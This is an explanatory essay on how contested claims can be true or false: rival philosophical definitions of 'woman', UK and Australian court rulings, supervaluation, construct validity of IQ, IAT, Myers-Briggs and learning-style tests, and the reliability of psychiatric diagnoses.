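Alex Byrne argued in 2020 that women are adult human females, with "female" referring to sex. English has "vixen" and "doe" for the adult females of other species, and it would be odd if it had no such word for our own. His definition also fits how people find out that someone is a woman. An archaeologist who establishes that a skeleton came from an adult human female will say it was a woman's, even without knowing how that person lived or was treated. And if a society swapped its gender roles, we would still call its adult females women.

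These arguments are good evidence that "woman" has a sense based on sex, but weaker evidence that it has no other sense. Many fluent English speakers sincerely apply the word to trans women, and in 2022 the Cambridge Dictionary added a second definition that covers adults who live and identify as female. Byrne can answer that speakers sometimes misapply a word or stretch it out of courtesy. But when enough people stretch a word for long enough, lexicographers record a new meaning, and philosophers have no agreed test for when a stretched use has become one.

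Haslanger's own definition is based on social position and has the same structure as her account of race. Roughly, someone is a woman if people observe or imagine bodily features that suggest she has a female role in reproduction, and if this marks her for subordinate treatment and helps keep her subordinate. The definition identifies what women in very different societies have in common without assuming that they share a psychology, and it picks out the group that a feminist theory of oppression has to explain. It also implies that a queen whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and Haslanger accepts consequences of this kind. She holds that feminism aims for a world with no women in her sense of the word, though there would still be females.

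Jennifer Saul considered the possibility that the meaning of "woman" varies with context. On this view, "she is a woman" is true in a context if she is human and resembles most people who have all the biological markers of female sex, in the respects that matter there. Having a cervix matters when a clinic sends reminders about cervical screening, so Anna does not count as a woman in that context. She does count when a city surveys women about street harassment, because how strangers see her is what matters there. This explains why sensible people give different answers on different occasions, and it suits the range of settings Schiappa examines in *The Transgender Exigency*, including schools, bathrooms, the military, sports and prisons.

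Saul herself saw a problem with this view. Among people who care only about chromosomes, "Anna is not a woman" is true. Anna can say that she is a woman by other standards, but she probably meant something stronger. Esa Díaz-León replied that the standards depend on what is actually relevant to the purpose at hand, including what is morally relevant, and that speakers can be wrong about this. The people who care only about chromosomes may then be saying something false. But on this account, nobody can work out whether the sentence is true without first settling a moral question, which may be the one they were arguing about.

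Katharine Jenkins objected that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom other people see as men. She proposed that feminists use two concepts, one for people whom society classes as women and one for people with a female gender identity, and reserve the word "woman" for the second. In her account, someone has a female gender identity if they have an internal "map" like one that would guide a person classed as a woman through the social and material realities of that position. A woman can have this map without following its norms. For example, she may never shave her legs but still feel that the expectation applies to her. The account takes people's own understanding of their gender seriously and does not make it depend on how strangers see them. Elizabeth Barnes raised the difficulty that some women with severe cognitive disabilities may have no such map. They would not count as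 women if the word referred only to gender identity, even though other people class them as women and treat them accordingly, sometimes very badly.

Robin Dembroff questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that the facts about which gender kinds exist, and who belongs to them, settle how we ought to classify people. Even if Byrne is right about the prevailing use of "woman", it doesn't follow that anyone should keep using the word that way. In 1950 a lawyer could correctly report that American law recognised no marriages between two men without arguing that the law should stay the same. For the same reason, neither Byrne's supporters nor his opponents can settle how the word should be used by citing a dictionary, old or new. This reasoning leaves open which usage is best. A speaker who wants to be truthful also still faces a practical difficulty, because if she adopts a recommended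 sense among people who use the prevailing one, she may leave them with a false belief about the person she is describing.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 63% of the philosophers who answered the question on gender accepted or leaned towards the view that it is social, 29% that it is biological, 22% that it is psychological and 4% that it is unreal. As with race, they could choose more than one answer. About half of those asked what to do with gender categories favoured revising them. The 63% do not necessarily disagree with Byrne, because the question was about gender and his claim is about "woman", which he takes to be a word for a sex. A philosopher could agree with him about the word and also think that gender, meaning the roles and expectations that societies attach to sex, is entirely social.

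### What a court can settle

A legal framework can give "Anna is a woman" a definite truth value. The best-known recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers*. Scotland had set a target that half of the non-executive members of certain public boards should be women. The Scottish Ministers' guidance counted trans women with a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal gender, towards this target. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 makes this change effective "for all purposes", unless other legislation provides otherwise. For Women Scotland, a feminist organisation, argued that the Equality Act 2010 did provide otherwise. Two Scottish courts disagreed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them and held that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, meaning a person's sex at birth.

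Much of the UK Supreme Court's reasoning was about making the Act workable. The court thought that the Act's provisions on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" has a biological meaning, and that the word should mean the same thing throughout. If a gender recognition certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, employers and service providers would owe different duties to trans people with and without one, and could not tell them apart because they may not ask. Trans people are still protected under the ruling. The Act separately prohibits discrimination on the ground of gender reassignment, and a trans woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

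Australian law gives a different result. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, had undergone surgery and changed the sex on her Queensland birth certificate to female. She joined a women-only app called Giggle for Girls in 2021, and lost access after its founder, Sally Grover, looked at her photograph and decided it showed a man. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act does not define "sex", and parliament repealed its definitions of "man" and "woman" in 2013. In May 2026, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia found on appeal that Grover and her company had directly discriminated against Tickle because of her gender identity (*Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026).

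That result depended on the meaning of "woman". Tickle had to show that Giggle treated her worse than other women because of her gender identity. If she had legally been a man, her sex would have explained her exclusion just as well. According to Equality Australia (2026), an advocacy group that intervened in the case, the court looked for the ordinary meaning of the words in modern society and held that Tickle was properly recognised as a woman under federal anti-discrimination law. Watson (2026) reported in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case* that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal in September 2026, which ended the case.

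The claim "a trans woman with a female birth certificate is a woman under the Equality Act" is false in Britain, and the corresponding claim about Tickle under the Australian Act is true. The claims don't contradict each other because each is relative to its own legal framework, and anyone can check them against the judgments.

Neither claim answers the question that Anna's colleagues were arguing about. The UK Supreme Court said explicitly that its role was to define "woman" only where the word appears in the Equality Act. That restriction matters because the Act defines a woman as "a female of any age", which includes a newborn girl, and nobody thinks this refutes the ordinary view that babies are not women. Legal definitions can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with what women are. The Scottish law on public boards originally counted some trans women without certificates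 as women, but a court struck that definition down in 2022 because it dealt with equal opportunities, a matter reserved to the UK Parliament.

Both courts appealed to ordinary language, but for opposite conclusions. The British judges held that, as a matter of ordinary language, the Equality Act's provisions on sex discrimination can only refer to biological sex. The Australian judges wrote that in ordinary usage a person's sex is not immutable, and cited a decision from 1993. Neither statement is strong evidence about how English speakers in general talk. The British court was interpreting specific provisions, and relied heavily on the ones about pregnancy. In the Australian case, Grover's lawyers barely developed their argument about the meaning of "sex", and the judges noted that they had not heard detailed argument on it. If a user asks "Are trans women women?", a model that answers "No,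 the Supreme Court has ruled on that", or answers "Yes" and cites the Australian judgment, has replaced the user's question with one about a particular country's law.

### True on every reading

If no framework settles the question and the speakers don't say what they mean, it may still be possible to assign truth values without choosing between the readings. Logicians developed a method for this called supervaluation, mainly for vague words such as "bald". An admissible reading is an acceptable way of making a sentence precise. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

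Suppose "woman" has three admissible readings: an adult whose sex at birth was female, an adult who identifies as a woman, and an adult whom the people around her generally treat as a woman. Anna's sister, who is not trans, identifies and lives as a woman. Their father identifies and lives as a man.

| Sentence | Sex at birth | Identity | Treatment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's sister is a woman | True | True | True | True |
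| Anna's father is a woman | False | False | False | False |
| Anna is a woman | False | True | True | Neither |
| All trans women are women | False | True | False | Neither |
| Every woman is an adult | True | True | True | True |
| Either Anna is a woman or she is not | True | True | True | True |

"All trans women are women" is false on the treatment reading because the people around some trans women treat them as men. The method's strangest result is in the last row, where the whole sentence is true although neither half is, because each reading makes one half true, but not always the same half. Some philosophers think this is reason enough to reject supervaluation. Others think it is an advantage, since it keeps the ordinary laws of logic without treating the word as precise.

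A verdict of "neither true nor false" is more useful than "experts disagree" because someone who gives it can say which readings make the sentence true and which make it false, and can be held to account for each. But the method is only suitable when the conversation doesn't make clear which reading is meant. If a nurse asks whether Anna is a woman because she needs to know whether to book a cervical screening appointment, the reading is clear and the answer is no.

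Somebody has to decide which readings are admissible. "Anna is a woman" becomes true if the sex-at-birth reading is removed from the list, and false if only that reading is left. The colleagues disagree about which of these lists is right, so whoever draws up the list takes a position in their dispute. Including every proposed reading isn't neutral either, because an extra reading can turn "true" or "false" into "neither" but can never do the reverse. If Anna's sister is a judge whom nobody subordinates, for example, adding Haslanger's reading means that even "Anna's sister is a woman" is no longer true. With a long enough list, hardly any sentence about women would be true or false.

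One reply is to admit a reading only if a substantial number of competent speakers use the word that way without special notice. This excludes Haslanger's reading, which she offered as a proposal for a particular purpose. The readings based on sex and identity would probably both qualify, although Byrne might say that the identity reading reflects a mistake or a courtesy. A tester could partly check the list against surveys and collections of written English, but someone would still have to decide how many speakers are enough, and, as Dembroff would point out, a count of speakers can't show how they ought to speak. Instead of requiring all the readings to agree, the tester could also give more weight to those a user is more likely to have in mind, an approach taken up in a later section. Either way, the tester can publish the list with the verdict, so that a reader who rejects one of the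 readings can remove it and see whether the verdict changes.

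## When a psychological test measures what it names

People disagree about who counts as intelligent or prejudiced, much as they disagree about who counts as a woman. But psychologists have built tests of intelligence and prejudice, and a test score seems harder to dispute than a word. People who take the Implicit Association Test (IAT) are timed while they sort words and faces, and may then read that their responses suggest a moderate automatic preference for white people over Black people. The score measures how quickly they pressed certain keys. Whether it also measures an attitude is a question of construct validity, and psychologists disagree about what would answer it.

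### What consistency can and cannot show

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, whatever it measures. Psychologists usually estimate it with a correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they line up perfectly. They may correlate people's scores on two occasions (retest reliability), their answers to different questions on the same test (internal consistency), or two judges' ratings of the same people.

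A bathroom scale relabelled "intelligence" would still give consistent readings, but it wouldn't measure intelligence. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

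Low reliability does limit what a test can show, because it weakens the test's correlation with everything else. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus random error, and the errors on two tests have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores. A test's reliability is then the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true scores. The errors spread each set of scores out without making the two sets vary together any more than before, so

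observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, apart from chance variation in a sample. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the limit is √0.40, or about 0.63. A researcher who observes a correlation of 0.15 between the tests can divide it by 0.63 and estimate that the true scores correlate at about 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance two measures share, so this correction raises that proportion from about 2% to about 6%.

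The corrected figure describes tests without error, which don't exist. An employer who selects staff with the real test gets predictions with a correlation of 0.15. The corrected figure is also too high if the errors in the two tests are related, for instance because people took both on the same tiring afternoon.

### The network around a construct

An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only needs to know whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job. An anxiety test has no comparable standard to be checked against, since doctors' ratings and sweaty palms are both imperfect signs of anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to defend a test in such cases.

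Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl add more imaginary findings. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class or career goals, although it should correlate with both if it measures ambition. The more of these results a theory of anxiety predicts, including the near-zero ones, the stronger the case that X measures anxiety.

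Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They concluded that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", because psychologists knew few of the laws about it.

People who attach different networks to a word therefore can't validate a test for each other. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the first will reject a test of aggressiveness on the same evidence that leads the second to accept it. "This test measures aggressiveness" has as many meanings as "aggressiveness" does, so the tester has to say which one she means.

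People can also come to trust a test more than the evidence that first supported it. They first accepted Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, they would trust the score and look for what was distorting the teachers' opinion. They compared this to the thermometer, which people first used as a substitute for the feeling of warmth and later used to correct it. The comparison is too favorable to psychology, because physicists also had a theory that explained why mercury expands.

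Few psychological tests have a network of this kind. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that Cronbach and Meehl gave good advice but that few researchers have followed it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues instead that psychologists should abandon nomological networks and evaluate theories separately from validating tests.

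Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) turned part of the 1955 programme into a calculation. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence). A researcher checks both by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations.

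When Campbell and Fiske did this with published data, the results were often dismal. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. The two measures of courtesy correlated at 0.13, and the two of honesty at 0.12. Yet the children's ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. The children seem to have been recording an overall impression of each classmate rather than judging each trait separately.

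A test can also fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. These correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. But the humour subtest correlated at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the mental-states subtest at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. The positive correlations among the three subtests were therefore not enough to show that social intelligence was a distinct ability.

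### Uses, consequences and causes

Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity in 1989. The definition quoted in *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) treats validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions people base on scores, including "the potential consequences" of using them. Suppose a mathematics test full of long word problems keeps recent immigrants out of an advanced class. That is a reason to check whether the test partly measures English. Messick thought a bad outcome counts against a test's validity if it comes from a flaw of this kind. If the test measures mathematics accurately and the school uses the scores unfairly, the school is at fault.

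In Michael Kane's procedure for defending an interpretation, testers write it out as a chain of inferences and look for evidence for each one. For the mathematics test, the chain runs from a girl's answers to her score, then to how she would do on similar questions, then to how she would cope in the advanced class, and finally to the decision to place her in it. Good evidence for one link does not support the others. American professional standards now take a similar approach. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes the 2014 edition as treating validity as an argument for one interpretation of the scores. The evidence can come from the test's content, the mental processes people use to answer, the pattern of their answers, correlations with other measures, and consequences.

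*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity doesn't depend on correlations with other attributes, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers. *Validity and Truth* (2003), by the same three psychometricians, had already stated the idea as a truth condition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the sentence "Scores on this test measure this attribute" is true.

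The causal account appeals to people who want to judge claims by whether they are true, because it separates a test's validity from the evidence for it. Messick treats validity as a summary of the evidence, so it changes when the evidence does. On the causal account, a test could be valid before anyone had good reason to think so, and a test with decades of supporting studies could turn out to measure nothing. Harmful use doesn't make a test less valid either, just as using a thermometer to torment someone doesn't make it a worse thermometer.

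The causal account depends on how strictly "cause" is read. Larroulet Philippi considers whether all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, must cause variations in the scores. No intelligence test would meet that standard, because it has a limited number of questions, and because motivation, mood and concentration also affect the scores. If only some variations in the attribute have to cause some variations in the scores, too many things count as valid tests. For example, if intelligence affects schooling and schooling affects income, income would be a valid measure of intelligence. He argues that the necessary strength of the causal link depends on what the researcher wants to find out, so even the causal account has to mention purposes. It also has to mention populations, since researchers don't assume that a questionnaire validated in France will work in Chile.

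The causal account also makes a test invalid whenever the attribute does not exist. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, prefers to separate whether the construct is legitimate from whether the test measures it. This distinction helps in arguments about contested categories, where a critic who says "IQ tests are invalid" may mean that the tests measure intelligence badly or that intelligence does not exist.

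### Whether validation neglects theory and values

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the practice of checking a test against everything else people know about the construct, but they argue that researchers who measure well-being don't do it. Many look for plausible correlations and ignore the question of what well-being is.

In this field, nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five questions about how good people think their lives are. Part of the early evidence for it was a correlation of 0.43, among 53 elderly people in Illinois, with interviewers' ratings of how active and self-directed they were. If a measure only has to correlate with something related, two questionnaires could both pass even if they gave different answers about whether money matters more than friendship. In one worldwide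 survey, people's judgments of their lives were more closely associated with material prosperity, while their reports of how they felt were more closely associated with factors such as being treated with respect and having friends to count on. No statistical test can show which of these is the better measure of well-being.

Alexandrova and Haybron's other example is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to shorten it. The shortened list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety, which matter much more to how well someone's life is going. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to assess "normative validity" as well, meaning how well a measure reflects what is important about the construct.

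The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* rejects the view that happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing correlate well enough for the choice between them not to matter. It cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's finding that different aspects of subjective experience relate differently to income, so the choice affects how important money appears to be. A defender of PANAS could say that its designers meant it to measure two broad dimensions of mood, and that the mistake lies with people who treat it as a measure of well-being. That is a fair defence of the designers, but as Kane would point out, the people who use it to measure well-being still need to justify doing so. Psychologists can also object that they have no training in philosophy and that philosophers disagree about well-being. Alexandrova and Haybron concede the disagreement and ask for little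 more than a short discussion in each validation article.

Their charge is strongest where a value judgment is part of the construct, as with well-being. It applies less to a test of how many digits someone can remember, because two researchers with opposite views of the good life can still agree on the count. The four tests below raise mainly factual questions, though the names people give the scores often imply a value judgment too.

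### General intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for it outside the West, using 97 samples from 31 countries and 52,340 people. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for many correlations. The initial analysis produced a single factor in 71 of the samples, and the first factor accounted on average for about 46% of the variation in test scores.

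Spearman explained the pattern by a common cause, general intelligence or g, that affects performance on every test. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with g and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If he was right, IQ tests come close to meeting Borsboom and colleagues' condition, because one attribute that varies between people produces much of the variation in their scores.

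Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same correlations could arise without any common cause. In their mutualism model, abilities help one another grow, as a large vocabulary helps a child follow an explanation in mathematics. In a version with two abilities, each ends up at its own starting potential, K, plus a fraction, M, of the other ability:

x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁.

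Suppose K₁ and K₂ vary equally from person to person and are unrelated. The correlation between the two abilities is then 2M / (1 + M²), which is about 0.38 when M is only 0.2. Factor analysis would find a general factor here too, but that factor would summarize the abilities, as a stock index summarizes share prices, and would not cause any of them.

Correlations from a single occasion can't distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers have followed people over time. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but the simplest common-cause model does not. The study covers only two abilities, though, and a common cause could operate while abilities also strengthen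 each other.

The evidence that IQ scores predict outcomes such as school grades and job performance is much less controversial. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues covered 240 samples and 105,185 people. It estimated the correlation between intelligence tests and school grades at 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. For job performance, textbooks long gave a corrected figure of 0.51. In 2024, Paul Sackett and colleagues analysed 113 studies from this century and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Part of the drop reflects more cautious corrections, so anyone who quotes such a correlation should say whether it is corrected.

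In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. Whether this is a gain in intelligence depends on whether schooling improves pupils' thinking in general or only their technique on the test, a distinction Cronbach and Meehl take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. Higher scores are consistent with the test measuring intelligence in the first case, but are evidence against it in the second.

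IQ scores are also limited as explanations of what one person does. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of the differences between people does not by itself describe a process inside any of them. Even if differences in g cause differences in scores across a population, it doesn't follow that a particular girl solved a puzzle because of her g. To show that, researchers would have to model how she solves puzzles.

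"IQ tests don't measure anything" is false, since whatever they measure helps predict school grades. "IQ tests measure general mental ability" is well supported if "general mental ability" means how well a person performs overall across many kinds of mental task, relative to others. If the term means a single cause of that performance, the claim is an open question.

### The Implicit Association Test

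In a race IAT, people press one key for white faces and pleasant words and another for Black faces and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairings switched. The score compares their speeds on the two versions. If someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words, researchers interpret the score as an automatic preference for white people.

Researchers don't agree on what an automatic preference is. Feest (2020) lists several theories in *Construct validity in psychological tests*. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who helped create the IAT, described implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people can't accurately identify by introspection. Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen think people usually do have some conscious access to their automatic reactions. Russell Fazio's model rejects the distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes.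 "The IAT measures implicit bias" therefore means something different under each theory, and calling it "unconscious bias", as people commonly do, assumes that the first theory is right.

People's scores vary a lot from one occasion to the next. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai found an average retest correlation of about 0.5. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average today will, on average, score only half a standard deviation above it next time. Cronbach and Meehl warned that whether instability counts against a test depends on the theory behind it, and attitudes might change with the situation. If they do, a score reflects someone's state when they took the test, and a website that presents it as a lasting trait is wrong.

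Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) separated the processes that contribute to the scores. The parts that reflect people's efforts to respond accurately were fairly stable within individuals. The parts that reflect their evaluative associations, which the test is meant to measure, had poor stability and modest reliability. Elder and colleagues could not tell whether the associations depend on context or are stable but hard to measure. Either way, some of the consistency in a person's performance may come from how they handle the sorting task, which Campbell and Fiske would have called method variance.

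Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict behaviour weakly on average. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, or less than 1% of the variance. A version that presents only one social category did slightly better, at 0.098. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 217 research reports and 36,071 people, found that the correlation depended heavily on study design. It averaged 0.37 in 13 cases that used a standard IAT, compared behaviour towards two groups and matched the behaviour closely to the attitude, among other features. In six cases that scored low on these features, it was 0.02. The 0.37 average is encouraging for the test's defenders, but it comes from a small,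 favourable part of the evidence. Kurdi and colleagues also judged most of the studies far too small.

Supporters and critics of the IAT have since tried to settle the matter together. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) studied 2,114 white Americans, using laboratory measures of discrimination and statistical models that allow for measurement error. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and indirect measures, which include the IAT, explained about another 2.5%. The collaborators agreed that their results could be read optimistically or pessimistically. Replicability-Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critic's blog post, criticizes the team for not including an IAT critic trained in psychometrics.

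It is also unclear whether the IAT measures something distinct from what questionnaires measure. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, reports finding no evidence of a separate implicit construct when he modeled data from several methods. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reaches the opposite conclusion from experiments about natural Black hairstyles. A hair IAT and a race IAT each helped predict white Americans' support for a Black plaintiff who alleged discrimination over her hair, even after the researchers controlled for the other IAT and explicit attitudes. This is evidence that the IAT adds some information, but it doesn't show that the added information is about an unconscious attitude.

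None of this bears much on whether discrimination exists. Feest describes an experiment in which science professors offered lower starting salaries to applicants with female names than to applicants with male names and identical résumés. She argues that a weak test of implicit bias is a reason to improve both the test and the concept, not a refutation of the concept. A truthful answer to "I got 'moderate preference', so am I racist?" would be that the result is a poor predictor of how this person will treat anyone, and might well be different if they retook the test next week.

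### Myers-Briggs types

Katharine Briggs and Isabel Briggs Myers developed the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from Carl Jung's ideas. It scores people on four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. It then splits each scale in two and gives the person one of 16 four-letter types, such as INTJ.

The Myers-Briggs scales measure something, because their scores correlate with scores on a questionnaire for the "Big Five" personality traits. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared the two in 468 adults in 1989. Ignoring signs, the correlations were about 0.7 between the Myers-Briggs extraversion scale and Big Five extraversion, and between the intuition scale and openness to experience. The thinking-feeling scale correlated with agreeableness, and the judging-perceiving scale with conscientiousness, at between 0.4 and 0.5. None of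 the four scales corresponds to neuroticism, the remaining Big Five trait.

McCrae and Costa found no support for the types themselves. If people were either introverts or extraverts, we would expect scores to bunch at both ends of the scale. Most people score near the middle, so two people just on either side of the cutoff get different letters even though they are more like each other than like the extreme scorers who share their letters.

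Splitting each scale in two also makes the results of a fairly reliable test unstable. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, the chance of scoring on the same side twice is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the retest correlation and the angle is in radians. With an r of 0.85, which is good for a personality scale, the chance is 82.3%. For four unrelated scales, the chance of getting all four letters again is 0.823⁴, or about 46%. This fits David Pittenger's 1993 report that as many as half the people who retake the test within five weeks get a different type.

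"You scored on the introverted side of the questionnaire" is sound, and "You are probably less outgoing than average" is reasonable if the score is well away from the middle. "You are an INTJ" is true within the Myers-Briggs scheme on the day of the test, but there is no good evidence that the person belongs to one of 16 natural kinds of people.

### Learning styles

In 2020, Philip Newton and Atharva Salvi combined surveys of 15,405 educators in 18 countries and found that about 89% believed in matching teaching to pupils' learning styles. Learning-style questionnaires typically ask whether someone prefers to take in information by looking, listening, reading or doing. People have such preferences, and a questionnaire can record them consistently. The matching hypothesis is the further claim that people learn more when the teaching suits their style.

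In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues described how to test the learning-styles hypothesis. Researchers sort learners by style, randomly assign them to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same exam. If the hypothesis is right, visual learners should do best with one method and auditory learners with another. In 2015, Beth Rogowsky and colleagues ran a similar study with 121 adults, who either listened to part of a book or read it. Their preference for listening or reading made no detectable difference to which format led to better comprehension.

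A 2024 meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger, covering 21 studies and 1,712 people, found that learners whose teaching matched their learning style scored on average 0.31 standard deviations higher. But only 26% of the learning measures showed a benefit of matching for at least two styles, which a crossover requires.

Matching lessons to learning styles can raise average scores without a crossover, in which each group does better with its own style. Suppose visual learners score 80 after a lesson with diagrams and 70 after a spoken one, while auditory learners score 74 with diagrams and 72 without. Matching raises visual learners' scores by 10 points and lowers auditory learners' by 2, so if the groups are equally large, the average gain is 4 points. But both groups do better with diagrams, so the school should give everybody diagrams. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger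 also found that many of the studies were of low quality, and concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too rare to justify widespread use.

"I'm a visual learner" is true of many people if it means that they like diagrams, but the evidence does not support telling them that they will learn more from diagrams than other people do.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each row of the table assumes the evidence in the rows above it. Learning-style questionnaires belong in the first row when the claim is about matching teaching to a student's style. IQ tests belong in the second row with strong evidence, and the IAT belongs there with weak evidence. Whether IQ tests also belong in the third row depends on the dispute between the common-cause and mutualism explanations, so the table uses a simpler skill as the example for that row.

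| What researchers have shown | What one may say | What still lacks support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are consistent | How the person scored, how that compares with other people, and how much the score is likely to change | That the test measures the attribute in its name, or predicts anything | "You prefer diagrams", but not "You learn better from diagrams" |
| The scores also predict an outcome | That people with higher scores tend to do better or worse on that outcome, by how much, and in which population | That the attribute in the test's name causes the outcome, or that a particular person will follow the trend | "Applicants with higher test scores did slightly better at work on average", but not "She will do well because she is intelligent" |
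| An attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores | That the test measures the attribute in that population, with a stated margin of error | That the attribute is inborn, fixed or good to have | "His reading score is low because he can't sound out unfamiliar words", but not "He will never read well" |

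## What a psychiatric diagnosis asserts

Like an IQ score, a psychiatric diagnosis is an inference from what a person says and does, since for most mental disorders no blood test or brain scan can replace the interview. But a diagnosis ends in a yes or a no, and its name often includes the word "disorder", so it asserts more than a score does. Someone who asks whether ADHD is "a real disorder" may want to know any of four things:

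- Do clinicians who see the same person separately agree on whether he has it?
- Is it a distinct condition with causes of its own?
- Does the diagnosis help anyone choose a treatment or predict what will happen to him?
- Is it a disorder, or just one of the ways in which people differ?

A diagnosis can be useful without identifying a disorder or a distinct condition. Pregnancy is a distinct condition that doctors identify reliably and find very useful to know about, but it is not a disorder. High blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure, so doctors had to choose a cutoff, but diagnosing it still helps them prevent strokes.

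### Whether clinicians agree

Around 1970, a joint US–UK project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* recounts that findings like this led to the introduction of explicit criteria for each diagnosis in DSM-III, the 1980 edition.

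To find out whether criteria help, researchers can't just count how often two clinicians agree. If each clinician gave a rare diagnosis to a random 5% of patients, they would still agree about 90% of the time, nearly always because neither had given it. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 60 people who went through the same structured interview twice. For lifetime major depression, 17 people met the criteria in both interviews, 37 in neither, and 6 in only one. The two results agreed for 54 of the 60 people, or 90%. In each interview, 20 people, a third of the total, met the criteria, so chance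 alone would produce agreement in 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3, or about 56%, of cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.77.

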